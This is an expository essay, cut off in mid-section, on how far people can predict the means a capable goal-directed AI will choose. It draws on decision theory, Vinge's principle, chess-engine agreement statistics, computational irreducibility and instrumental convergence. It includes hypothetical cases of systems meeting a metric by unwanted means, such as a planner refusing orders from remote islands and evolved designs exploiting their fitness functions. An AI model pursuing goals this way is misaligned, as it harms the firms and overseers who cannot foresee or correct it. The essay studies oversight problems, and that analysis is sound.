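# How predictable are the means a capable goal-directed system would choose?

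## What does it mean to predict an agent's means?

To predict an agent's means is to say beforehand how it will pursue its goal. In decision theory and artificial intelligence (AI) research, an agent is anything that chooses among actions in order to bring something about. People are agents, and for many purposes so are companies, chess programs and the AI systems that now write software or make bookings for people. In war and games, each side has long tried to predict what the other will do. By 1960 the same problem applied to machines, because a checkers program could by then beat the person who wrote it. Someone who hands a task to a capable system would also like to know what it will do along the way, since a system that plans better than its owner may take steps the owner never considered.

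A *final goal* is what an agent wants for its own sake. *Instrumental means* are whatever it does or acquires in order to reach a final goal, as when a person saves money to buy a house. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, with responses to events, meant to bring about a goal. Saying that a machine "wants" something need not imply that it feels anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *True Believers*, describes a strategy in which an observer predicts a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. This strategy can work whatever goes on inside the system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, similarly uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. An agent can be very skilled in this sense and still have a final goal that people find pointless.

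Decision theory gives the idea of a good choice an exact form. Give each possible outcome *o* a number U(*o*), its utility, which is higher the better the outcome serves the agent's final goal. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

that is, the utility of each outcome times its probability if the agent does *a*, added up over all the outcomes. The ideal agent of the theory takes the action with the highest expected utility.

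Suppose a firm ships everything from one warehouse, takes five days on average to deliver an order, and tells a planning system to reduce that average. The system chooses the option with the highest expected number of days saved. Leasing a second warehouse would save three days if the council grants a permit and nothing if it refuses, while switching to a faster carrier would certainly save 2.5 days. If the system puts the chance of a permit at 90%, it expects the lease to save 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 days, so it chooses the lease. A manager who puts the chance at 80% expects the lease to save 2.4 days, and so predicts that the system will switch carriers. The manager knows the goal and the options and reasons correctly, but predicts the wrong action because the two estimates of the permit's chance differ by ten percentage points. The manager's forecast of the saving, 2.5 days, is still close to the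 2.7 days the system expects.

### Four levels of prediction

Someone might try to predict four things in the delivery case. The *result* is whether the average falls. The *kind of means* is the general type of step the system takes to lower it, such as acquiring storage space nearer to customers. The *route* is the particular way it takes that step, such as leasing a warehouse in Leeds rather than renting shelves from a rival in York. The *exact act* is the single action it takes at a given moment, such as offering a certain landlord a certain rent on a Tuesday morning.

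People can often predict what result an agent will achieve but little about how the agent will achieve it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. He is confident because he believes that the friend intends to go there and knows the way. If either belief is false, his prediction that they will arrive is no more reliable than his guesses about the turns.

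A predictor can also forecast an agent's exact movements without recognizing what kind of act they are. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, a set of course notes on Dennett, describes Martians who can calculate the exact motions of a stockbroker's fingers as he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. If they do not also see him as someone with beliefs and desires, they miss a real pattern, which is that different finger movements, or a letter, would have placed the same order.

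The boundaries between the levels depend on how finely one describes things. "Leases a warehouse" is a route if the kind of means is "gets more storage", but it is a kind of means if the route is "leases the one in Leeds". A forecaster therefore has to fix the description before the event, or a vague forecast could be scored as a precise one. The result, as defined here, also doesn't cover everything that a plan brings about. For example, the system could also lower the average by refusing orders from remote islands. The forecast "the average will fall" would then be correct, even though the refusals might infuriate the firm.

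### Prediction comes in degrees

Treating predictability as all-or-nothing leaves out most of what matters. Suppose an analyst lists 20 routes that the delivery system might follow. Eight are ways of getting storage nearer to customers, and the other twelve involve carriers, packing and so on. Each route can begin with any of 50 exact acts, which makes 1,000 acts in all. The analyst gives the Leeds lease a probability of 30% and spreads another 50% over the other seven storage routes. She has no idea which landlord or day the system will pick, so she divides the 30% evenly among the 50 acts that could begin the Leeds lease. She bases her prediction of the result on the system's record in earlier tasks. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to other cases.

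| Level | The analyst's forecast | Chance of a hit for a random pick | Analyst's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | The average falls by two days or more | no fixed figure | 90% |
| Kind of means | More storage near customers | 8 in 20, or 40% | 80% |
| Route | A lease in Leeds | 1 in 20, or 5% | 30% |
| Exact act | One offer, to one landlord, on one day | 1 in 1,000, or 0.1% | 0.6% |

If her probabilities are sound, her forecasts of the route and of the exact act are both six times as good as chance, but the route forecast is wrong seven times out of ten and the act forecast is almost always wrong. Whether the system counts as predictable therefore depends on which row is used.

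Claims that AI is unpredictable usually concern the bottom row. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to foresee "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. He adds that this does not rule out statistical forecasts that beat a random guess, so his definition is consistent with every number in the analyst's table.

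### Foresight, recognition and the use of computers

Failing to think of a plan is different from failing to see that it is good. Suppose the system proposes to pack the orders for Scotland first, because the northbound lorry leaves two hours before the others. Nobody at the firm had thought of this, but any warehouse clerk sees the point at once. Now suppose it proposes to divide 4,000 products between two warehouses in proportions that follow from a forecast of demand in every postcode. The managers can read the whole list and still not know whether the plan is good. Yampolskiy quotes the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for the extreme case, in which an agent can win by options that people would not recognise as winning even if shown them in advance. The distinction matters for oversight because seeing a plan before the system acts on it helps a firm much less if it cannot recognise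 a good plan than if it merely failed to think of one.

Predictability also depends on what the forecaster has to work with. Someone with a copy of the planning program, the same inputs and the same random numbers can run the copy to find the exact act. This is a real forecast if the copy finishes first, though a machine has then done the planning and the person may understand no more than before. Vinge's principle is the claim that people cannot, unaided, predict exactly what an agent will do in a domain where it is smarter than they are, so it does not rule out such forecasts. But the inputs to a real plan include events that have not happened yet, such as a landlord's reply. And for some programs there is no quicker way to learn what they do than to run them, a property that Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility.

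Even then, a coarser forecast may take little computation. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple local rules. They found that some irreducible automata, whose exact behavior can't be predicted without simulating every step, become predictable when described at a larger scale that leaves out small details. This result doesn't establish whether the same is true of a planner, which searches for actions that serve a goal.

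In one of Dennett's examples, the coarse forecast needs almost no computation. Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* quotes his contest between an Earthling and a Martian who can predict our behaviour in every detail without referring to beliefs. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and both hear her repeat the news that the caller will be home early, within the hour, and is bringing the boss to dinner. She then asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. From what the caller wants, the Earthling can predict that two people will arrive with a bottle, without needing to know which shop sells the wine.

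### From goal to act and from act to goal

So far the observer has known the goal and tried to predict the action, but often an observer sees the action and has to infer the goal. Robotics researchers call a motion *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) formalized the two properties as inferences in opposite directions, and modelled both by assuming that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. Their experiments supported the model's prediction that the two properties can conflict.

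Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a motion given a goal into the probability of a goal given a motion, shows the conflict. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand close together, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be the target. The arm starts with a straight reach 60% of the time when the target is the left cup and 55% of the time when it is the right one. It starts with a wide swing to the left 5% of the time for the left cup and 0.5% of the time for the right. An observer who knew the target was the left cup would consider the straight reach twelve times as probable as the swing. But for the observer who doesn't know, seeing the straight reach raises the probability of the left cup from 50% to only 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.55), or about 52%, while seeing the swing raises it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or about 91%.

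Ordinary motion planners look for short and efficient paths, so they tend to produce predictable motion. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports that later studies have confirmed that legible motion is better at conveying a robot's intent, usually through some exaggeration towards the goal. The designer has to build in that exaggeration, because it does not help a planner that optimizes only for delivery times. Similarly, a lease in Leeds would reveal little about whether a system had been told to save fuel or to save days, since it would suit both goals about equally well.

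### From Wiener to Bostrom

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main evidence was a checkers program that learned. The simplest game programs gave fixed weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and chose the move with the highest total. The learning program stopped from time to time to search its past games for the weights that corresponded best to winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer with tactics that, in Wiener's words, "may be quite unforeseen". The factors it could weigh remained fixed, so the programmer still knew what kind of consideration was behind every move, but he could no longer predict the move itself.

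Wiener distinguished games like checkers from noughts and crosses, where a player can go through all the possibilities and no sound move need surprise anyone. He thought war and business were more like checkers. He also saw that a machine can escape people's understanding through speed alone, without being cleverer than they are, because they may grasp what it is doing only after it has finished. In his example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity. Its output is the most predictable thing about it, but the factory fills its stores with bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner faces bankruptcy before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

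The novelist Vernor Vinge ran into the same difficulty when writing fiction. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that in 1962, while still at school, he wrote about a chimpanzee with a computer joined to its brain, meaning to go on to the "important" story, about the first human being with such a link. He never wrote it. When he once tried something similar, the editor John W. Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A novelist has to supply the exact steps a character takes, down to the dialogue, and cannot invent these for a character smarter than the novelist. The result is easier to supply: a general in the chimpanzee story says that with more time the animal would probably have found an escape that worked, without saying what it would have been. Vinge advised writers to keep characters of superhuman intelligence offstage, or to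 show them as children or in disguise.

Vinge later made the point about history as a whole. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" wherever they tried to imagine a world with minds greater than ours. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated this claim with him on an email list. Hal Finney pointed out that even insects can predict people to some extent. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people who might catch it, without understanding human society. But butterflies owe their caution to countless generations that lived alongside large animals, and nobody has had that sort of experience with a superhuman planner, so the comparison helps Vinge's critics less than it seems to. In the same exchange, Vinge put his view more mildly, writing that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively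 less understandable" than those of the past, which leaves room for coarse forecasts.

In 2012 Bostrom listed at least three grounds on which one might predict even a superintelligent agent. The first is *design*. If its makers can give the agent a stable goal of their choosing, one can predict that it will pursue that goal. The second is *inheritance*. An agent copied from a human brain may keep that person's motives, though Bostrom warns that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. The third is *convergent instrumental reasons*. Some means help with so many final goals that one may expect an agent to choose them even if one doesn't know its final goal. He thinks this third ground becomes stronger as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice the instrumental reasons that apply to it.

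For the delivery system, design lets us forecast the result, provided that the firm has stated what it really wants, which Wiener's factory owner had not. Convergent reasons let us forecast the kind of means, such as acquiring more storage, money or information. Inheritance could in principle support a more specific forecast. A faithful copy of the firm's logistics manager might well favour Leeds because the manager always has. Wiener had already described another basis for prediction, the agent's past behaviour. He wrote that Nelson planned his battles around the skill and experience his opponents had shown, and a chess player may use an opponent's past games in the same way. From past behaviour, a forecaster can learn about habits that could not be inferred from goals. Past behaviour is a weaker guide to a machine that reviews its own games and changes how it plays between them.

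## Can anyone predict the moves of a better planner?

Vinge's principle rests on an argument about copying. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a person could tell, unaided and in every position, which move Deep Blue would make.
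2. In a game of her own, she could then work out at each turn what Deep Blue would play, and play it.
3. Someone who always plays Deep Blue's moves plays as well as Deep Blue.
4. Deep Blue plays better than she does.

Steps 1 to 3 imply that she plays as well as Deep Blue, which contradicts step 4. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can predict all of its moves.

The argument works only if the forecaster can do whatever she predicts. This is true in chess, where anyone can push a pawn. But a spectator who predicts that a sprinter will run 100 metres in under ten seconds can't do the same, and a manager may foresee that a rival will buy a warehouse he could never afford. The argument therefore applies to skill at choosing among options that both parties have. Both must also have the same information. Chess players see the whole board, but if the delivery system has read a landlord's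 email and the manager hasn't, he may predict the wrong lease even though he plans just as well. Showing him the email would solve that problem, but it wouldn't make up for a lack of planning skill.

Arbital also restricts the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. A careful person can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can play it better and step 4 is false. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) grants that people can verify a fixed noughts-and-crosses program from its source code and explain everything it does. Someone who hasn't read the code may still guess the wrong move, because several opening moves lead to a draw against good play. But she will know that the move will come from a short list and will understand it when she sees it.

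### What the proof leaves open

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy gives a general version of the argument as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. She could then make the same decisions, so she would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

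Whether the proof works depends on what "smart" means. In a comment below Arbital's entry, a reader objects that a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's computations by hand and so predict its moves exactly. Suppose a program examines 100 million positions before each move. At one position per second, without sleep, the person would need more than three years to find a single move. She would choose the same moves as the program, but far too late to use them in a game. The proof therefore needs to either count speed as part of being smart or give the forecaster a time limit. Arbital's version is similarly restricted to what people can predict "without machine aid". Neither version excludes running a copy of the program.

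The proof also doesn't establish how often a person's predictions fail. It refutes the supposition that she predicts *every* decision correctly, so it shows only that she gets some of them wrong, which could mean half of them or one in a thousand.

Chess ratings give an idea of how weak this conclusion is. An Elo rating is a number that goes up when a player does better than expected and down when the player does worse. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan and his co-authors give the formula that links ratings to results in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (2014). If the weaker player's rating is *d* points lower, that player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

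1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

*A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) gives chess ratings of 2800 for players of world-championship calibre and 3544 for the program Stockfish 16. People and programs rarely meet in rated games, so the comparison is rough, but a difference of 744 points gives the person an expected score of about 1.4%. Someone who copied Stockfish perfectly would score 50% against it, since Stockfish would in effect be playing itself. Suppose the person plays whatever move she predicts Stockfish would make, and still scores 1.4%. Her game is identical to the perfect copier's until her first wrong prediction, after which she can lose at most one point relative to the copier. For her score to fall from 50% to 1.4%, she must therefore make a wrong prediction in at least about 49% of games. If each side makes 40 moves and she is equally likely to go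 wrong at each of hers, independently of the others, she could predict about 98% of moves correctly and still fail that often.

The copying argument alone doesn't rule out a person who predicts 98% of Stockfish's moves. No such person is known, and the share people can actually predict is surely much lower. Estimating that share requires looking at games.

### How often strong players find the engine's move

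One way to predict a stronger player is to look for the best move and assume that the stronger player will find it too. So the share of moves on which human players agree with a chess program, or *engine*, is a rough measure of how well they could predict it. The measure is rough because the players were trying to win, and someone trying to predict the engine might do better by learning its tendencies.

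Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, measured how often chess players chose the same move as Rybka 3, the top-rated engine of its time. They used tournament games from 2006 to 2009 between players of nearly equal rating, and left out the first eight turns, repeated positions, and positions in which either side was more than three pawns ahead. Players rated around 1900 played Rybka's first choice 45.0% of the time. The figure was 50.3% for players rated around 2300 and 56.3% for those around 2700, who were among the best in the world.

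These figures are far better than chance. A player has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, so a random guess at the first move is right 5% of the time. But a forecaster who is right 56.3% of the time will still rarely predict a long sequence. If her successes are independent, she will get ten moves in a row right about 0.3% of the time.

Two players can disagree about a move without either being less skilled. *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (Regan, 2023) reports that even the top programs agree with one another on only 75–80% of moves at the settings used there. Often several moves are about equally good, especially in endgames where many lead to a draw, and small differences between programs then decide which move each lists first. A forecaster as strong as the engine would therefore still miss a fifth to a quarter of its moves, many of them in positions where the choice hardly matters.

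Predictability also depends on the position. Regan and Haworth base their statistical model on the principle that a player is more likely to choose the best move when it is clearly better than the others. If five moves are about equally good and the rest are much worse, each of the five should have a probability of about 20%. Regan and colleagues later used the model to estimate how often a player rated 3050 would agree with an engine's first choice. They projected 57.1% for positions from a 2013 championship between computers and 65.0% for positions from tournaments in which people played with computers' help. The second figure was higher because the teams of people and computers had steered their games into positions with fewer reasonable moves, where a strong player's choice is easier to guess. A superhuman planner should likewise be easier to predict when only one option is any good,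 provided that the forecaster can recognize this.

In the same data, Rybka's first choice matched the moves of the 2700 players more often than those of the 1900 players, so the engine predicted the stronger players better. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested 15 versions of Stockfish that searched to different depths. They used online games between players rated 1100 to 1900, with roughly 500,000 positions for each band of 100 rating points. Every version also predicted stronger players more accurately than weaker ones. The versions that searched deepest were the best predictors at almost every level, even though they played far better than the people they were predicting.

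The researchers got better predictions by training a neural network, Maia, on human games instead. Maia learns which moves people make, without searching ahead, and each version was most accurate for players rated near those in its training games. Skill at chess alone is thus a poor basis for predicting weaker players, because a forecaster also has to know what mistakes they tend to make.

This complicates the idea that better agents are harder to predict. For a strong forecaster, an improving player becomes easier to predict as long as the improvement removes mistakes the forecaster would not have made. Further improvement makes prediction harder only when the player finds good moves the forecaster would have missed. The copying argument implies that this must happen eventually, but it doesn't establish how fast. To measure that, an experimenter would have to ask the same people to predict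 the moves of increasingly strong engines, which none of these studies did.

### What computability theory adds

The copying argument concerns unaided people, but some results in computer science also limit forecasters who have computers. One is Rice's theorem. As Yampolskiy summarizes it, no effective method can decide whether a program will show a particular non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a specific output. A behaviour is non-trivial if some programs show it and others don't.

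No checker can tell, for every program, whether the program will print the word "lease". Suppose one could. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and prints "lease" exactly when the checker's answer is that it won't. Whichever answer the checker gave about this program would be wrong.

The theorem doesn't settle whether people can predict a particular program. Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Rahwan and Cebrian, who write that Turing and Church showed one cannot ensure an algorithm has certain properties without running it. This is too strong as a claim about every algorithm, since Yampolskiy grants that the noughts-and-crosses program can be verified from its code. Another computer can also find the move of a chess program that has to move within three minutes, by running the same code. The theorem applies just as much to programs that play terrible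 chess, so it can't explain why people are worse at predicting Deep Blue than at predicting a beginner.

Computational irreducibility is more relevant, since it concerns how much computation it takes to find an answer when one can be found. If a program is irreducible, there is no shortcut to running it, so a forecaster needs about as much computing power as the planner. A person with pencil and paper could not keep up, and a firm that wants to check every action of its planning system in advance may have to run the planning computation twice.

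Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reply that this matters only to someone who wants to know every detail. They studied the 256 simplest cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells with the value 0 or 1, and a rule that sets a cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. They grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a value that discarded some of the detail, and searched for a rule that the blocks would follow. They accepted a coarse rule only if, from any starting row, running the automaton and then discarding the detail gave the same result as discarding the detail first and then running the coarse rule.

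Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if we group its cells in threes and give a block the value 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow a much simpler rule, under which a block stays 1 only if both its neighbours are 1. We can therefore predict that long stretches of 1s will shrink from both ends until they disappear, even though we cannot predict what any single cell will do in the meantime.

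Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse rules for 240 of the 256 automata. Not all of these rules make the automata more predictable, because some are about as complex as the originals. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 they knew to be provably irreducible, and the predictable coarse version they found for it is trivial. The pattern 01010 can occur in the starting row, but rule 110 never produces it, so one can predict that it will not appear later. They could not tell whether the remaining 16 automata have no coarse rule or their computers were too slow to find one.

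Of the coarse facts about a planner, people most want to know whether it will reach its goal. They may be able to predict this because a planner chooses each action for its effect on the goal. This reason has little to do with blocks of cells, since no cell in an automaton chooses actions that way.

### The same forecast of moves, opposite results

*Vingean uncertainty* means that as an agent's skill rises, we become less sure of its moves and more sure of its success. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate it with the chess engine Stockfish 17 in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that they could not predict the moves Stockfish would make against them but could easily predict that it would win. The Elo formula also lets us forecast results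 without predicting any moves. It gives a player an expected score of 36% against someone 100 points stronger and 15% against someone 300 points stronger.

A forecaster can know more about the result of a game than about the moves that determine it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary opponent named RandomBlue. A forecaster playing against Deep Blue writes down how likely he thinks it is to make each legal move in each position. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The forecaster then has the same forecast of the next move for both programs, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

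Suppose the program has five legal moves, A to E, and exactly one is best. The best move gives the program a 90% chance of winning and any other move gives it 30%, assuming that a strong program plays all the later moves. The forecaster doesn't know which move is best, but gives A a 40% chance of being best, B 25%, C 20%, D 10% and E 5%. He is sure that Deep Blue will find the best move, so these are also his probabilities for what Deep Blue will play. By construction, they are his probabilities for RandomBlue as well.

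| Move | Chance that either program plays it | Program's chance of winning if RandomBlue plays it | Program's chance of winning if Deep Blue plays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 54% | 90% |
| B | 25% | 45% | 90% |
| C | 20% | 42% | 90% |
| D | 10% | 36% | 90% |
| E | 5% | 33% | 90% |

When RandomBlue plays a move, the forecaster learns nothing about how good the move is. His estimate for A stays at 0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 30% = 54%, and his estimate for E stays at 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 30% = 33%. But when Deep Blue plays E, he concludes that E was the best move. He raises his estimate for E from 33% to 90% and lowers his estimate for A from 54% to 30%.

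Before either program moves, he gives Deep Blue a 90% chance of winning and RandomBlue, averaged over its five possible moves, a 46.5% chance. The difference would grow in a real game, because RandomBlue would draw again at every turn. Its chance of choosing the best move is 0.40² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.05², or 27.5%. Its chance of choosing the best move in all of five positions like this one is about 0.16%.

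None of this breaks the rules of probability. For either program, the chance of winning is the sum, over all the moves, of the chance that the program plays the move times the chance that it wins *given that it chose that move*. Deep Blue's choice depends on which move is best, so it is evidence of how good the move is, while RandomBlue's choice is not. The two programs differ only because the forecaster can't work out every consequence of the rules. If he could, he would give the best move a probability of 100%, and RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue. In Yudkowsky and Soares's terms, the rules of chess already settle what follows from each move, but people don't know most of these facts, and a surprising move from a better player reveals one of them.

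Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by *Bayesian surprise*, which is how far an observation shifts the observer's beliefs. This measure distinguishes the two programs, although each move is as probable from one as from the other. On the usual logarithmic scale, seeing Deep Blue play E shifts the forecaster's beliefs about which move is best by log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, while seeing it play A shifts them by only 1.3 bits. Seeing RandomBlue play E does not shift them. As a rule of thumb, Yampolskiy proposes that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the forecaster and the agent. He gives no data for this, and the disagreements between top engines suggest that some surprise would remain even if the two were equally intelligent.

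Arbital also claims that an unexpected move from Deep Blue should make the forecaster expect it to do better in the game than he had thought. That doesn't happen in the table, where Deep Blue's chance of winning is 90% whichever move it plays. It would happen if the forecaster had been unsure how good the surprising move was. Suppose he knows that the usual move gives Deep Blue a 60% chance of winning, and thinks that an odd-looking sacrifice has a 5% chance of being worth 90% and is otherwise worth 20%. If Deep Blue sacrifices, his estimate of its chances rises from 61.5% to 90%.

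But suppose he had been almost certain that a sacrifice would work. He thinks there is a 95% chance that it would give Deep Blue a 90% chance of winning, and a 5% chance that it would give only 20%. He knows that a quiet move would give 50%. If Deep Blue plays the quiet move, he learns that the sacrifice must have had a flaw, and his estimate of Deep Blue's chance of winning falls from 88% to 50%. So a strong player's surprising move can be good news for the opponent. Arbital's claim is right in the more usual case, in which people know fairly well how good ordinary moves are and are unsure about the strange ones.

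All of these conclusions depend on knowing which program is playing. Suppose the forecaster thinks his opponent is equally likely to be Deep Blue or RandomBlue, and then sees it play E. Both programs had a 5% chance of playing E, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and he learns nothing from the move about which one he faces. He has to see how the game develops. People who watched AlphaGo, a Go program, play move 37 in 2016 were in a similar position, except that they also knew the program's record.

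An agent can also be hard to predict without being especially capable. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital entry on an AI that searches a part of a rich domain people find hard to think about. People could find its strategies unpredictable even if it were less competent than they are overall. So the fact that nobody foresaw a plan is not by itself a reason to expect it to succeed.

### What a forecast of success assumes

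To predict that an agent will succeed, a forecaster has to assume that the agent is capable enough in the relevant domain, that its goal is achievable, and that he knows what that goal is. In a game against Stockfish, all three assumptions are so obvious that nobody mentions them, but in other situations any of them can be false.

Skill in one domain is weak evidence of skill in another. Stockfish, for example, can only play chess. Even within a domain, the evidence of skill can be out of date. In 2023 a young Indian player, Velpula Sarayu, beat strong opponents at a European tournament although her official rating was 1845. Regan explains that her rating had fallen far behind her strength because India had little officially rated chess during the pandemic. He estimated her real strength at 2398 with one formula and 2224 with another. Against an opponent rated 2400, the Elo formula gives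 her an expected score of about 4% at her official rating, but about 50% or 27% at Regan's estimates. Anyone who relied on her official rating would have confidently predicted that she would lose games she won. A firm that judges an AI system by last year's tests could underestimate it in the same way.

The forecast is also only a probability, even when the ratings are right. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) reports that players rated 100 points above their opponents win about 70% of the games that aren't drawn. It also includes a game in which a player rated 1551 beat one rated 2573. The formula gives the weaker player an expected score of about 0.3%, so a large enough database should contain a few results like this.

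Whether an agent can achieve a goal depends on the world as well as on the agent. No amount of skill will win noughts and crosses against a careful opponent, and Deep Blue could not save a game in which its opponent already had a forced checkmate and knew it. In ordinary chess, a good defender can often prevent a stronger player from winning. In the 2016 analysis, players rated above 2600 had the white pieces in about 120,000 games. They won more than 55,000, drew 50,000 and lost 15,000. It would therefore have been much safer to predict that the stronger player would avoid losing than to predict a win.

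Physical limits also let people make predictions about agents far more capable than themselves. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thinks it ridiculous to claim that people can say nothing useful about a world with dominant AI, since they can at least use the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities. Yampolskiy also quotes an example from Arbital, that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. People can make this prediction without knowing what the agent wants, but they must have the relevant laws right, and the same source cites the gap between tenth-century and twentieth-century knowledge as a reason for doubt. Predictions based on chemistry are fairly safe, but those based on human psychology are much less so, because people keep discovering new ways to influence one another.

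Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had designed it to search for winning positions. They could conclude that it would try to win, and would search effectively, without being able to predict its moves. Arbital calls this sort of reasoning *Vingean reflection*. It matters most when an agent designs its own successor, because the agent must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. The agent has to check a general claim, such as "whatever action the successor takes, it will first have established that the action serves the goal", rather than a specific one, such as "the successor will take action 17, and action 17 is good". In mathematical terms, the successor's actions appear only inside a quantifier, a phrase such as "for every action".

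A forecast of the result has to account for uncertainty about the goal. Suppose an observer is 70% sure that the delivery system is trying to lower the average delivery time, and 95% sure that it will succeed if so. He can then give a lower average a probability of only 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5%, plus the chance that the average falls while the system pursues something else. Making the system more capable might raise the 95% to 99%, but it wouldn't change the 70%. It may still be safe to predict that the system will reach whatever goal it has, but the firm can't work out from that what will happen to its deliveries.

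In a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom proposed handling this uncertainty by listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each plausible set of values would define an "attractor", the state of the world that best satisfies it, and one could predict that the world would settle into one of these attractors. How useful this is depends on how short the list is and on whether the makers of a superintelligence would succeed in giving it the values they intended.

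Bostrom also predicted, without specifying a superintelligence's values, that it would start to colonize space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. In a more modest example from Arbital, people find a huge, well-designed alien machine that contains superconducting cables. They can guess that the cables carry electrical power efficiently from one place to another without knowing what the power is for. Inferences like these rely on instrumental convergence, since space and energy would help with a great many goals. They limit how unpredictable a capable agent can be, even when nobody knows what it wants.

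## Why can the best plan look strange to people?

The cables in Arbital's alien machine are easy to interpret because people build cables too. But an agent may reach its goal by means that people have never tried or have given up on. Here, a plan is *strange* if someone who knows the field would have given it a very low probability before seeing it. Strangeness therefore depends on the observer as well as the plan. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) likewise treats surprise as part of the experimenter's subjective experience.

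Their survey collects 32 stories from *digital evolution*, in which a program makes random changes to a population of designs, scores each design with a *fitness function*, and breeds from those with the highest scores. The program selects designs only by their scores, whether or not those scores reflect what its user meant. The stories show how selection alone can produce strange plans.

### A wider search

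People mostly choose among plans they already know. An agent that can generate and score plans using little computation can consider far more of them, and the best plan in a very large set can be better than the best in a small one, even if the plans in the large set are worse on average.

Suppose there are 100 familiar plans and a million unfamiliar ones. Scores in both groups follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The unfamiliar plans average 0, and the familiar ones average 1 because people have already discarded many bad ideas. Only about 16% of the unfamiliar plans are better than the average familiar one. But the best of 100 draws is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is about 4.9 above it. The best familiar plan therefore scores about 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, while the best unfamiliar plan scores about 4.9.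 An agent that finds the best plan overall will choose an unfamiliar one about 99% of the time.

With a larger head start of three standard deviations, the best familiar plan scores about 5.5 and usually beats the best unfamiliar one, which scores about 4.9. The two groups are level when the head start is about 2.4 standard deviations. A wider search could overcome even the larger head start, but the agent would have to consider a billion unfamiliar plans, a thousand times as many, to raise the best of them to about 6.1.

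The calculation also assumes that the plans' scores are independent, but real plans come in groups of similar ones. If the million unfamiliar plans form 1,000 groups of near-copies, and all the plans in a group have the same score, the agent has only 1,000 different scores to choose from. The highest of those averages about 3.2, below the 3.5 of the best familiar plan.

An experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici, described in the survey, shows how many unfamiliar solutions there can be. They evolved controllers to drive small robots, each with two wheels and two light sensors, towards a light. In the textbook design, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so the robot steers towards the light. Many of the evolved robots instead reversed into the light or approached it while spinning in lopsided circles. The researchers found that spinning designs filled an extremely large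 part of the search space, while the textbook design needed a delicate balance and filled a tiny part. Spinning also kept working at high motor speeds, tolerated differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner. But because spinning was so much easier to find, the experiment doesn't establish that it was the best design available.

### Variables left out of the objective

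The computer scientist Stuart Russell described another source of strange plans in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can change "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

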